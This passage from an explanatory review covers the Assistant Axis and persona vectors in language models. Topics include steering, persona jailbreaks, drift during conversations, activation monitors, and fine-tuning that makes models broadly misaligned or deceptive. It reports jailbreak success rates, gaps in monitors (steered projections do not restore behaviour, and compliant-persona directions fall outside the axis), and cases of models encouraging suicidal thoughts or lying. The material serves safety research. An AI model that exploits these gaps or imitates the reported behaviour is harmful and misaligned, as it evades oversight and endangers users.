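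Lu and colleagues projected the default assistant's mean activation onto the ten largest components and compared it with the range of the roles, where 0 and 1 are the two most extreme roles on a component. On the first component, the assistant was 0.03 from one end. On the other nine, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 (the exact middle) from the nearest end. The assistant was bound to differ from the role-played characters in some way, because the prompts asked for different things, but it did not have to differ along the direction that best separates the characters from one another.

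In all three models, the role vector closest to the default assistant was "generalist", "interpreter" or "synthesizer", and "generalist" ranked near the top in each. The closest traits differed between models, and included calm and methodical for Gemma, pensive and educational for Qwen, and strategic and diplomatic for Llama.

### Defining the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as

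A = d − r̄,

where d is the mean activation of the default assistant and r̄ is the mean of the role vectors from answers in which the model fully played its role. They leave out the "somewhat" vectors, which come from answers where the model still identified itself as an AI. They compute a separate axis at every layer.

In the invented example, suppose the model fully played all four roles and the default assistant's mean activation was (9, 7). The axis is then (9, 7) − (5, 4) = (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit vector (0.8, 0.6). The assistant's projection on it is 9 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.6 = 11.4, the consultant's is 9.4 and the ghost's is 3.4. A high projection means that the model's activations resemble the default assistant's, and a low one means that they resemble those of a model fully playing another role.

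The axis is close to the first component but not identical to it. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on how to tell one mind from another in language models, treats them as the same direction. This is a reasonable simplification because both separate assistant-like roles from the rest. In the invented example, their cosine similarity is 0.99. In the real models, it was above 0.71 at the middle layer and above 0.60 at every layer. These values are high for a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. But a cosine of 0.71 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so the two directions could have different effects.

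Lu and colleagues recommend the difference of means because the first principal component is the direction of greatest spread, which may have nothing to do with the assistant. In Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier model than the one in their main experiments, the default assistant did not lie at one end of the first component, and the component did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from others. The difference of means avoids this problem because its calculation includes the default assistant. It also always points towards the assistant, whereas the sign of a principal component is arbitrary.

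The drawback, as with trait vectors, is that the subtraction produces a vector even in a model where the assistant has no clear direction. If the axis agrees with the first component, that is useful evidence that it reflects something real, and a researcher who skips the map of characters loses that check. Steering along the axis and steering along the first component had similar effects in the three main models. But Lu and colleagues tried capping only in Qwen and Llama, and there capping along the first component reduced harmful answers less than capping along the axis.

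### Steering along the axis

If the axis represents how strongly a model is acting as the assistant, moving activations along it should change the identity given in the model's answers. To test this, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles near the assistant end, including researcher, debugger and lawyer. Unsteered models usually take on such roles while still identifying as AI systems. The researchers combined four system prompts for each role with five questions, including "What is your name?" and "Are you a large language model?". They steered at a middle layer, at every token, and used DeepSeek-V3 to classify each answer as coming from an AI assistant or from some other identity.

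Steering away from the assistant made all three models more likely to adopt another identity. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it said without steering that Alibaba had developed it, and with steering that it had been born in São Paulo. Qwen was the most likely of the three to say it had lived a human life. Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman identities, and Llama adopted human and nonhuman ones about equally often. Llama also needed less steering, since even without it the model sometimes gave itself a human name when assigned a role.

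With stronger steering, the answers became theatrical. Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose, and Gemma, told to be a judge, wrote "I am the gavel". Anthropic, whose researchers worked on the study, suggests in its summary that this style may be the extreme of average role-playing. This fits how the axis is built, since its far end is the mean of hundreds of characters and steering toward it doesn't lead to any one of them. Strong steering can also push activations well past that mean, to values the model may never reach in normal role-play, which could explain some of the strangeness.

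Lu and colleagues' second test, of safety, used jailbreaks from a dataset by Shah and colleagues. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and these ones assign the model a persona that is likely to comply with harmful requests. The researchers sampled 1,100 pairs of a persona prompt and a harmful question, covering 44 categories of harm. Without steering, the jailbreaks succeeded between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent of the time, depending on the model. When asked the same sort of questions without the persona, the models gave harmful answers between 0.5 and 4.5 per cent of the time. The persona therefore caused nearly all of the harmful answers, which makes this a good test of a direction meant to control persona. DeepSeek-V3 again judged the answers, and it agreed with a human evaluator on 91.6 per cent of 200 answers.

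Steering towards the assistant significantly reduced harmful answers in all three models. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models, because the steered models usually discussed the topic but gave harmless advice. For example, when asked how to disrupt businesses that damage the environment, Llama suggested boycotting them and reporting them to regulators. Steering away from the assistant raised the rate of harmful answers slightly, and at high strengths it degraded the text.

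*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) later measured the effect of steering in nine languages, using a judge to count the answers that gave clear and useful help with a harmful request. The rate was 51.1 per cent without steering, 22.9 per cent when steering towards the assistant (coefficient +0.75) and 57.7 per cent when steering away from it (coefficient −0.50). An axis extracted in English reduced harmful help nearly as well as one extracted in the language of the conversation.

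Lu and colleagues' examples also show that steering can make an answer harmless for the wrong reason. Asked how to avoid detection while exploring other people's systems, the steered Qwen model recommended encryption, multi-factor authentication and regular updates, which is advice for someone defending a system. The model didn't refuse, and it appeared to misinterpret the question. A judge that scores only harm would count this as a success. If steering makes answers vaguer in general, some of the safety gain comes from a loss of ability, so capability tests are needed to interpret the safety results.

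The steering experiments also did not include a random direction of the same size as a control, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did for trait vectors. Lu and colleagues compared the axis only with the first component, which points roughly the same way. General disturbance from steering is an unlikely explanation for the identity results, because it would not make a model invent a birthplace and a career in fluent prose. It is a more plausible explanation for part of the fall in harmful answers, since any strong push could make a model worse at staying in a role and giving detailed instructions.

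### The axis before post-training

Post-training could have created the axis. To find out, Lu and colleagues ran two experiments on base models, and these support slightly different claims.

For the first, they took the answers that the post-trained Gemma model had written in its various roles and ran them through the base version of Gemma. They recorded the base model's activations and repeated the analysis. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the post-trained model, and the default assistant again lay at one end of the first component. Role vectors for the same role had a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the two models, though part of this may come from what all the role vectors have in common. The result shows that a base model already distinguishes these characters in nearly the same way as the post-trained model when it reads them.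 Because the base model only read the text, this doesn't show that it would play the characters in the same way.

The second experiment tested whether the axis affects what a base model writes. Lu and colleagues extracted the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then used it to steer the base versions. They gave these models sentence openings to complete, such as "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as". They collected 400 continuations for each opening at each steering strength, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted them into categories.

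As the researchers steered towards the assistant end, the speakers in these continuations were more often therapists, consultants or others in supportive professions, and less often people with a religious purpose. They also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, and Llama's became less creative and curious. All these speakers were human. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly inherits helpful, harmless human characters from pretraining and picks up further associations, such as being an AI, during post-training.

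Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who found that trait vectors from late in pretraining still steered the finished chat model, reach a similar view. They describe the assistant as closer to a particular configuration of traits formed in pretraining than to something new. They therefore argue that developers who want to control which traits a model can express should intervene in pretraining, especially in its earliest stages. Post-training still matters because a base model contains the assistant direction but does not act as the assistant by default, and post-training determines where in the space of traits the model's default behaviour lies.

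The base-model experiment also shows that the choice between the axis and the first component can matter. When Lu and colleagues steered base Gemma with the first component, they got more speakers in professional jobs and fewer in mental health jobs than with the axis. The two directions therefore give different measures of how assistant-like a therapist is. In base Llama 3.1 70B, where the first component did not pick out the assistant, steering with it gave ambiguous results.

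### What a single direction misses

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the assistant probably doesn't correspond to one straight line in activation space. Models may represent some of its properties nonlinearly, and others may be stored in the weights and not appear in the activations. Later studies give more specific reasons to think the axis is incomplete.

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) broke the assistant down into much smaller parts. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild an activation using a few directions from a large learned set. These directions, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts. The team worked mainly with Gemma 3 4B and confirmed the key findings on Llama 3.1 8B. They compared three settings: the default assistant, the model playing one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory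 robot and a dog), and the model writing a story with characters in it.

The assistant shared many features with the role-played characters and very few with the story characters (44 and 7, respectively, at the middle layer studied). Amplifying some features brought out the assistant. Four of these, all at the earliest layer studied, made the model step outside its role or story and comment on it, and three of the four did so even after a character had already replied in the conversation. Other features gave a character the assistant's habits, such as repeatedly offering help, without changing who the character claimed to be.

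Danilov and colleagues conclude that a model playing a character keeps a core of assistant features and adds others on top. If this also holds in larger models, it limits what the Assistant Axis can capture. The axis is the default assistant's mean activation minus the mean for role-played characters, so a core present in every role would cancel out almost completely. The axis would then measure how deeply the model is in a role and miss much of what makes it an assistant. The evidence comes from small models, four characters and a few hundred features left after heavy filtering, so it is best treated as a reason to run the same tests on larger models.

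The axis also has to be distinguished from nearby directions that affect safety. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) compares it with the refusal direction and with a vector for a compliant persona, extracted at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. It treats the compliant-persona vector as structurally distinct from both the axis and the refusal direction. A model could then become more compliant without moving far along the Assistant Axis, and someone who monitored only the axis could miss the change.

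The most direct challenge to using the axis as a control comes from *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of how models' behaviour changes over long agentic coding sessions. Its steering test on Qwen 3 32B, using the axis that Lu and colleagues released, measured how far the model's projection had fallen in a long session compared with a fresh one. It then multiplied that gap by a dose and added the result back along the axis at layer 32. If the projection were 10 in a fresh session and 6 in a long one, a dose of 1 would add 4. As the dose rose to 1.5, the projection recovered smoothly, but the judge's score for the model's manner did not recover with it.

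This result is for one model and one layer, and the test measured manner, whereas Lu and colleagues measured claimed identity and harmful answers. They also had to apply capping at several layers at once to get useful effects, so steering at one layer may have been too weak for a long session. But the result shows that a normal projection doesn't guarantee normal behaviour. Steering changes the projection directly, whatever else has changed in the model's activations, so the projection after steering isn't evidence that the intervention worked, and researchers have to check the model's answers.

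### Which models the result covers

Lu and colleagues' three main models are dense transformers, in which every token passes through all of a layer's weights. Many newer models use a mixture of experts, where each layer contains several sets of weights and the model sends each token through only a few of them. Many are also reasoning models, trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Lu and colleagues tested neither kind, and they turned off Qwen's thinking mode. They also note that none of their models was a frontier model, and call for others to repeat the work on the kinds of model people commonly use.

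Trait vectors work in at least some mixture-of-experts models. Izawa and colleagues steered one, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and found no single layer at which the direction of a trait vector changed sharply, unlike in their smaller dense models. *Persona Matters* (2026) applied trait steering to gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open mixture-of-experts model, and to two dense Qwen3 models to study how it affects writing and grading short answers.

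These studies make it likely that the Assistant Axis can be extracted from such models too, since their residual streams can still be recorded and steered. But neither study mapped characters or measured a default assistant, and no published work seems to have repeated the full analysis on a mixture-of-experts or reasoning model. Steering could also be less predictable in a mixture-of-experts model, because changing an activation may send a token to different experts.

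Role vectors are harder to define for reasoning models. A role vector averages activations over all the tokens of an answer, but a reasoning model writes both a chain of thought and a reply to the user. It might plan in its usual assistant manner how to play a ghost, then write the reply as the ghost. Averaging over both would mix the two characters, while averaging over the reply alone would ignore most of the tokens the model wrote. Researchers would probably need to compute a separate axis for each kind of text and test whether the two axes point in similar directions.

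## Measuring drift away from the assistant during conversations

Researchers can also use the Assistant Axis to measure drift, by recording where a model's activations fall along it without changing them. Lu and colleagues did this for their three models during simulated conversations, to find out which kinds move a model away from the assistant and whether a model that has moved is more likely to give harmful answers.

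### Reading a position on the axis

For each reply, the researcher averages the activations over the reply's tokens at one layer and projects that average on the axis:

p = ā · u,

where ā is the mean activation and u is the axis scaled to length 1. In the earlier invented example, u was (0.8, 0.6), the default assistant's projection was 11.4 and the ghost's was 3.4. Suppose a reply has two tokens, with activations (8, 4) and (4, 6). They average (6, 5), which gives p = 4.8 + 3 = 7.8. To judge whether 7.8 is low, the researcher needs the model's normal range, which can come from projecting answers the model gave as itself. If nearly all of those fell between 10 and 13, this reply lies well outside the range, about halfway between the assistant and the ghost.

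A normal range applies to one model and one layer, and perhaps to one language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* reports that the default assistant's projection is higher in high-resource languages (those with a lot of available text). An operator who sets the lower limit from English conversations could therefore get false alarms from ordinary conversations in other languages.

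Averaging over a whole reply also hides short shifts. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) instead projects the activations onto several persona vectors at every step of a model's reasoning, then computes the average, standard deviation and final value for each trait. Two reasoning traces with the same average can differ widely in standard deviation and final value.

### Four kinds of conversation

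Lu and colleagues used a second language model, the auditor, to play the user. They wrote five user personas for each of four domains: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. One persona was a graduate student who talks to a chatbot late at night when their therapist isn't available. Another was a media artist who treats such conversations as shared world-building. A model then generated 20 topics per persona, giving 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each domain. The target model had no system prompt. The researchers repeated everything with three auditors, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, so that the quirks of one simulated user would not drive the results.

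For each turn, the activations were averaged across all conversations that had lasted that long, and the average was projected onto the assistant direction. During coding and writing conversations, the models moved slightly but stayed in the assistant's range. During therapy and philosophy conversations, they ended up much lower, and this held for all three models with all three auditors. Gemma also moved away from the assistant in some writing conversations, probably because users asked for particular creative voices. Llama moved furthest in discussions of AI subjectivity and was most stable in writing.

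These results show which subjects make a model drift, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. The auditor's instructions stated its purpose as "evoking interesting persona behavior" in the other model, and told it to skip pleasantries and write at most two sentences at a time. People checked that the transcripts read naturally, but the users were still language models following instructions. Lu and colleagues call for a study with human users to confirm the trend.

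### What the word "drift" implies

The researchers then measured how well the user's latest message predicts a model's projection. They converted about 15,000 user messages per model into vectors with a small embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings near each other. They then used ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights to avoid fitting noise, to predict the projection of the model's next reply and the change in projection since its previous reply. R², the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, was between 0.53 and 0.77 for the projection but only 0.10 for the change.

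The regression fits a picture in which each reply's position depends mostly on the latest message, whereas "drift" suggests that each reply starts where the last one ended and moves a little further. The latest message explains only 0.10 of the variation in the change between replies, but we should expect a low figure on this picture. Suppose that a reply's position depended only on the latest message plus some noise, and that successive messages were unrelated. Half of the variation in the change would then come from the previous reply, so the latest message would explain half as much of the change as of the position, or 0.27 to 0.39. Successive messages in a real conversation resemble each other, so much of their effect cancels out when one position is subtracted from the next, which lowers the figure further. A value of 0.10 therefore doesn't require any momentum in the model.

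The regression doesn't rule out momentum from earlier turns. As Lu and colleagues point out, a message sent on the twelfth turn reflects the eleven before it, so the regression can't fully separate the effect of the message from that of the history. But it does suggest that the curve falls mostly because the user's messages become steadily more intimate or more insistent and the model responds to them. Anthropic's summary describes the models as drifting steadily away from the assistant, which fits the curves but could mislead a reader about the cause.

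A conversation can drift far even if the model has no tendency to keep moving in the same direction, because each side's reply shapes the other's next message. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had language models debate controversial topics with each other for 20 turns, and tracked embeddings of the text rather than activations. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies began in much the same region as those of other models, then moved to a region characteristic of that model. The same happened when the two copies had no assigned sides. When two different models debated, one often influenced the other more. Claude Haiku influenced its partners strongly, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. One explanation that Ko and Geiping cite is that each speaker returns a slightly stronger version of the other's tendencies, and the small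 increases compound.

This is also a reason to be cautious about the simulated users. An auditor that is a language model may lead the target model, or follow it, in ways a person would not. Using three auditors guards against the habits of any one but not against habits they share.

### Messages that move the model

Lu and colleagues grouped the user messages by meaning and looked at which groups came before the highest and lowest projections. Requests for a bounded task, technical questions, requests to edit a text and practical how-to questions kept the model near the assistant. Four other kinds of message came before low projections:

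- pressing the model to reflect on itself, for example by accusing it of hiding behind its training
- demanding an account of what its experience is like
- asking for writing in a specific voice, such as something rougher and more ironic
- disclosing something emotionally painful, such as shaking hands in a pottery class

Only the first two pressure the model. A person who mentions their shaking hands isn't trying to change the model's character, and a person who asks for an ironic voice wants the model to sound like someone else.

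Familiar requests can also return a model to its assistant character. In one conversation, a jailbreak made Qwen play a broker of inside information, so its projection was low from the start. Questions about the broker's background lowered the projection further, while requests for explanations raised it. Qwen consistently answered the early unethical requests, but after enough explanations its projection returned to the assistant's range, and it refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

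Long coding sessions complicate the finding that coding causes little drift. *ContextEcho* uses 57 real sessions donated by developers, some with more than a thousand user turns. At various points in a session, its harness copies the conversation, asks the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as its favourite programming language, and then discards the copy. A judge scores from 0 to 3 how far the answer keeps the usual assistant manner. For comparison, the harness asks the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. A model might reply that it has no preferences after the filler, but name Python and give reasons after the real session.

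On one representative session, the gap was at least 0.30 points in absolute value for 17 of 23 models. It appeared early, did not grow with session length, and remained after compaction, in which the coding tool condenses the history to save space. A history from an unrelated session shifted the answers about as much as the real one. These results fit a model that responds to the kind of text in its context better than one that changes gradually over a session. The size of the effect is uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, the average gap was 0.165 points by the primary judge's scores, but the scores from five judge models differed even on whether the gap was positive or negative.

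The findings from *ContextEcho* and the simulated conversations are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Lu and colleagues read activations while the model wrote about code, in conversations of at most 15 turns. *ContextEcho* scored answers to personal questions that interrupted the work. A model may well stay close to its assistant character while it debugs a program and then answer a question about its tastes more freely than it would in a new chat.

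### From a low reading to a harmful answer

To test whether distance from the assistant predicts harm, Lu and colleagues built two-turn conversations. The first turn combined one of their 275 role prompts with one of ten harmless questions, giving 2,750 openings. The second turn asked one of 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. For each opening, they measured the projection of the first reply and the share of the 440 questions that drew a harmful answer.

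The further the first reply was from the assistant, the more harmful answers followed, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52 depending on the model. Openings at the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. This distance accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation between openings, and much of the rest depends on which character the model is playing. For example, the angel and the demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

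So the two ends of the scale are not equally informative. A reading near the assistant end is fairly good evidence that the model will refuse a harmful request, at least when nobody has altered the activations, since steering a model's projection back to normal did not restore its manner, as the previous section described. A low reading shows that the model is writing unlike its default self and that its trained safeguards may be weaker, but not which character it has taken on or whether any harm has occurred.

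This experiment also tested assigned roles rather than gradual drift. The role prompt was still in the conversation when the harmful question arrived, so the first reading may have predicted the second answer mainly because both depended on that prompt. The evidence that drift without a role prompt leads to harm comes from a handful of case studies, including the conversation in which Llama encouraged suicidal thoughts. They show that harm can accompany a falling projection, but a few selected conversations can't show how often it does.

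Ordinary requests produce low readings too. Danilov and colleagues built a similar axis between the assistant and role-played characters, and used it only as a measuring scale, without claiming it was the one true assistant direction. Amplifying storytelling features moved the activations along this axis in the same direction as amplifying features active in role-play. They suggest that a model may distinguish the assistant from a character with partly the same machinery it uses to distinguish the assistant from a story. A monitor based on such an axis would therefore probably flag a novelist's drafting session as well as a dangerous role-play.

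The regression gives some reason to doubt that the projection on the Assistant Axis works better than reading the conversation, because a small embedding model recovered over half of the variation in the projection from the user's message alone. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that a related kind of monitor, which estimates harmfulness from activations, works no better than the model's own behaviour when both methods raise equally many false alarms. The projection needs the same comparison before an operator relies on it.

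### Readings from real users

The main study with live human users measured traits rather than the Assistant Axis. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, had 246 people each hold two ten-minute conversations with Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers extracted vectors for six traits, among them empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. They read the activation a at the last token of the user's message, before the model began its reply, and computed

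s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²,

where v is the trait vector and ‖v‖ its length. This gives the projection in units of the trait vector's own length. For the flattery vector (1, 2, 2) and the activation (4, 1, 3), the projection is 4 and the score is 12/9, or 1.33. Because the reading is ready before the reply, an interface could warn the user in advance. They then rescaled the scores, so that the traits were comparable, using the highest and lowest values from simulated conversations.

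Participants rated the model on each trait from −10 to 10, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from −1 to 1. Without a chart of the scores, the ratings were typically 0.6 to 0.7 away from them. Participants' ratings after talking to the model were slightly further from the scores than their guesses from the system prompt alone. In the second conversation, people who saw a chart came closer to the scores than people who did not, by about a third of a standard deviation. A chart that updated on every turn worked better than a fixed one.

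But the study treats the activation score as the correct answer, and some of its own cases cast doubt on that. One participant asked for advice on making friends, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible rating, although the empathy score was negative on every turn. Karny and colleagues count this as the largest possible error by the participant, but they acknowledge that the replies read as supportive. The monitor may have been wrong instead. In another conversation, the empathy score dropped to −0.65 when the participant turned to retirement savings, and stayed low. That participant did find the model cold, but the score may also partly reflect the topic, since questions about savings call for less warmth.

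The researchers validated the scores with system prompts that asked for each trait at ten levels. The scores tracked the requested level closely, with an R² of at least 0.90 for every trait, but this doesn't show whether they track the model's replies, which are what users care about. Under the assistant prompt, simulated messages designed to bring out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66, but those designed to bring out sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either the messages barely made the model more sycophantic or the vector didn't detect the change, and an operator watching for sycophancy would need to know which.

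Chat logs provide evidence from longer and more dangerous conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the conversations of people harmed by long relationships with chatbots, including one who died by suicide. Recurring themes were intimate language, mistaken beliefs about AI sentience and encouragement of the user's grandiosity, and the relational themes were associated with extremely long conversations. These themes overlap closely with the emotional disclosure and talk about AI experience that lowered the projection in the simulations. All the participants had been harmed, so the logs can't show how often such conversations end badly. They also don't include activations, so we can't tell whether the models' projections fell.

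No developer appears to have reported using the Assistant Axis to monitor a deployed product. Lu and colleagues list real-time measurement in deployment as future work. Anthropic has released a research demo with Neuronpedia, a public platform for exploring the insides of models. Visitors can watch the projection onto the axis while chatting with a standard model and one with capped activations.

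## Predicting character shifts from the training data

Researchers can use persona vectors both to measure and to predict the lasting character shifts that fine-tuning can cause. To measure a shift, they compare the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's and see how far the model has moved along a trait. To predict one, they run the training data through the original model before fine-tuning and estimate how far training on that data would move the model. The prediction is more useful because a developer can act on it before producing a flawed model.

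### Measuring the shift after fine-tuning

To measure a shift that has already happened, researchers give both models the same neutral questions and compute

s = (ā₁ − ā₀) · u,

where ā₁ is the fine-tuned model's mean activation, ā₀ is the original model's, and u is the trait vector scaled to length 1. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, used 50 questions without a system prompt and eight trait vectors. They note that Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between the shift along a vector and how strongly the fine-tuned model expressed the trait. According to a news report by VentureBeat, this held for both intended and unintended shifts.

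The correlation makes the vector a reasonable diagnostic, but it may be weak evidence about causes. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues averaged activations over the models' answers, and a model that writes crueller answers will have activations typical of cruel text, whatever made it write them.

### The projection difference

Chen and colleagues call their measure for use before training the projection difference. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, restate it. Each training example has a prompt x and a response y. The untuned model writes its own response, y′, to the same prompt. The example's score is

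P = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

where v is the trait vector and a is the activation that the untuned model computes when it processes the prompt followed by the given response. A positive score means that the training response lies further along the trait than what the model would have written. The average score over all examples is the dataset's score.

This invented example reuses the flattery vector (1, 2, 2), scaled to length 1. One dataset contains ordinary wedding toasts, and the other contains feedback that praises bad business plans. For the first business plan, the training response has activation (4, 1, 3) and the model's own response has (5, −1, 0). Their projections onto the vector are 4 and 1, so the difference is 3. The table gives the projections for two examples from each dataset.

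| Dataset | Training response | Model's own response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toasts, example 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Toasts, example 2 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Business feedback, example 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Business feedback, example 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The training responses have an average projection of 5 for the toasts and 3.5 for the business feedback, so a developer who looked only at these projections would discard the wrong dataset. The model already fills wedding toasts with praise, as any writer would, so training on them should barely change how much it flatters people. The differences average 0 for the toasts and 3 for the feedback, which ranks the datasets correctly. Kowal and colleagues make the same argument about the simpler score v · a(x, y), which they call the vector filter. This score can be high for data that resemble what the model already generates, and training on such data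 would have little effect.

Kowal and colleagues also relate the projection difference to influence functions, an older way of estimating how much a training example changes a model's behaviour. An influence function combines the gradient of the behaviour with respect to the weights, the gradient of the training loss on the example, and a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss. Their method, Concept Influence, uses the activation along a trait vector as the behaviour. They simplify it to the dot product of the trait vector with the loss gradient at one layer by replacing the curvature matrix, and a second matrix that links the test input to the training example, with the identity matrix. They then get the projection difference by treating that gradient as proportional to the difference between the two responses' activations, a step they argue for informally. Because of these simplifications,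 the projection difference ignores how an example would change the weights, and we should expect it to be least reliable when training on one subject changes behaviour on another.

### Ranking datasets and flagging single examples

Developers can use the projection difference to rank whole datasets or flag single examples. VentureBeat reports that a dataset's projection difference was highly predictive of how the model's behaviour would shift. But a dataset's score is an average, so a small amount of bad data may barely raise it. If 50 of 1,000 examples score 3 and the rest score 0, the dataset scores only 0.15, although sorting the examples by score would put those 50 at the top. According to The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors*, the method found examples in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chats, that promoted evil, sycophancy or hallucination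 but had not been flagged by people or an LLM judge.

Both news reports describe the original researchers' results, but Kowal and colleagues, mostly at the research organisation FAR.AI, ran a separate test. They used four datasets from the persona vector work: extreme opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and wrong solutions to grade-school maths problems. Half of the examples in each were harmless. They scored every example, removed the highest-scoring ones, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the rest, and had a judge rate how evil or sycophantic the models were.

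Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the trait score in every setting, and training on them alone raised it. Training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent could produce a more evil model than training on the full mixture. The researchers retrained the models instead of only checking the scores against labels, so the results show that the scores identify examples that affect the trait. The test used the same models, datasets and judge as the original work, so it is better evidence that the result can be reproduced than that it holds widely.

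Each method's performance depended on the subject of the data. Methods based on projection beat ordinary influence functions when the flawed data resembled the test questions, as with medical advice and opinions. On the maths data, the vector filter sometimes failed completely, and the projection difference became less reliable than the gradient-based methods. Concept Influence did best on the evil trait in Qwen. For sycophancy, the projection difference worked best on the opinions and medical data. Kowal and colleagues suggest this is because the untuned Qwen model was already somewhat sycophantic, so subtracting what the model would have said anyway helped.

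The projection difference is much faster to compute than the gradient-based methods. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with the projection difference and 1,170 with Concept Influence. The projection difference takes longer than the vector filter mostly because the model has to write its own responses. At the same rate, a million examples would take about 39 hours with the projection difference and about 16 with the vector filter. Kowal and colleagues also ran Concept Influence on answers sampled from the fine-tuned model, so in that form it cannot be used to predict shifts before training.

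They then tried the methods on OASST1, a collection of human-written conversations, about 2 to 3 per cent of them toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2 7B Base on all the English data raised its score on a test of multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5 per cent of examples that the vector filter rated safest gave the same conversation score, but an evil score of 0.8. The evil scale runs to 100, so the gain in safety is small in absolute terms. The vector filter did best overall here. A pretrained model's own replies may be a poor baseline, since it hasn't yet learned to answer as an assistant.

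In preference training, a model learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, so the rejected response can serve as a baseline for the preferred one. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, subtracted the rejected response's activation from the preferred one's for all 378,341 pairs used to train OLMo 2 7B. They had noticed that the model became more likely to comply with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit. They computed a direction for this behaviour and ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between their activation differences and this direction. Removing 30,000 top-ranked pairs and retraining cut the rate of harmful answers by 63 per cent, to 2.9 per cent. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs instead cut it by 78 per cent.

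Ranking all the pairs cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for an LLM judge. However, the direction came from comparing the model's answers before and after preference training, so the method can explain a known problem but not predict one. Its advantage is that it can trace behaviours that nobody had thought to extract a trait vector for.

### Why wrong answers can make a model malicious

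Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on invalid maths solutions made models more evil, according to Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, even though wrong maths answers contain no malice. To investigate, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues had a model write wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, then rewrite them to be more and more wrong, and sorted the answers into five levels of error. In the trivia data, a mild error put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid and an extreme one had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

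They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on answers at each level of wrongness, then asked it unrelated questions. When the training answers were about maths, the share of misaligned responses rose from 4 per cent after training on the mildest errors to over 60 per cent after training on the worst. In all four subjects, misalignment was greater when the original model had found the training answers less believable, with correlations above 0.8 on the questions Betley and colleagues had used. The model also shifted further towards dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism as the training answers became more wrong.

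Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the cause is a conflict inside the model. After fine-tuning, it gave wrong answers when it wrote freely, but still assigned the true answer a higher probability when it chose from a list. A model in this state asserts things that it represents as false, as a liar does. As with the insecure code, the data may teach the model to be a certain kind of speaker, and the model may take on that speaker's other habits along with the lying.

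Their second experiment varied how the training data presented the same false claim. For each of twelve facts that the model already represented as true, such as the United Kingdom's vote to leave the European Union, they generated two sets of answers that contradicted the fact. For the first set, they told the model writing the answers to answer incorrectly and never admit it. For the second, they described a world in which the false claim was true. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the first set produced more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and models that still represented the true fact more strongly were more misaligned.

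This is better evidence than the comparison of error levels, because extreme errors differ from mild ones in many ways. But the two sets also differed enough in wording that a simple classifier could tell them apart by word counts alone, so the evidence isn't decisive. The answers written under the instruction to be incorrect might contain traces of a deceptive speaker that are unrelated to belief.

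### A shared direction for broad misalignment

Work by Soligo and colleagues in 2025 helps explain why such different data have similar effects. According to Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, they found that models misaligned by training on different narrow subjects had converged on nearly the same direction in the residual stream. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) adds that Soligo and colleagues could reproduce the misaligned behaviour with a single rank-one LoRA adapter. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights. A rank-one addition can change a layer's output along only one direction, so one direction can be enough to make a model broadly misaligned.

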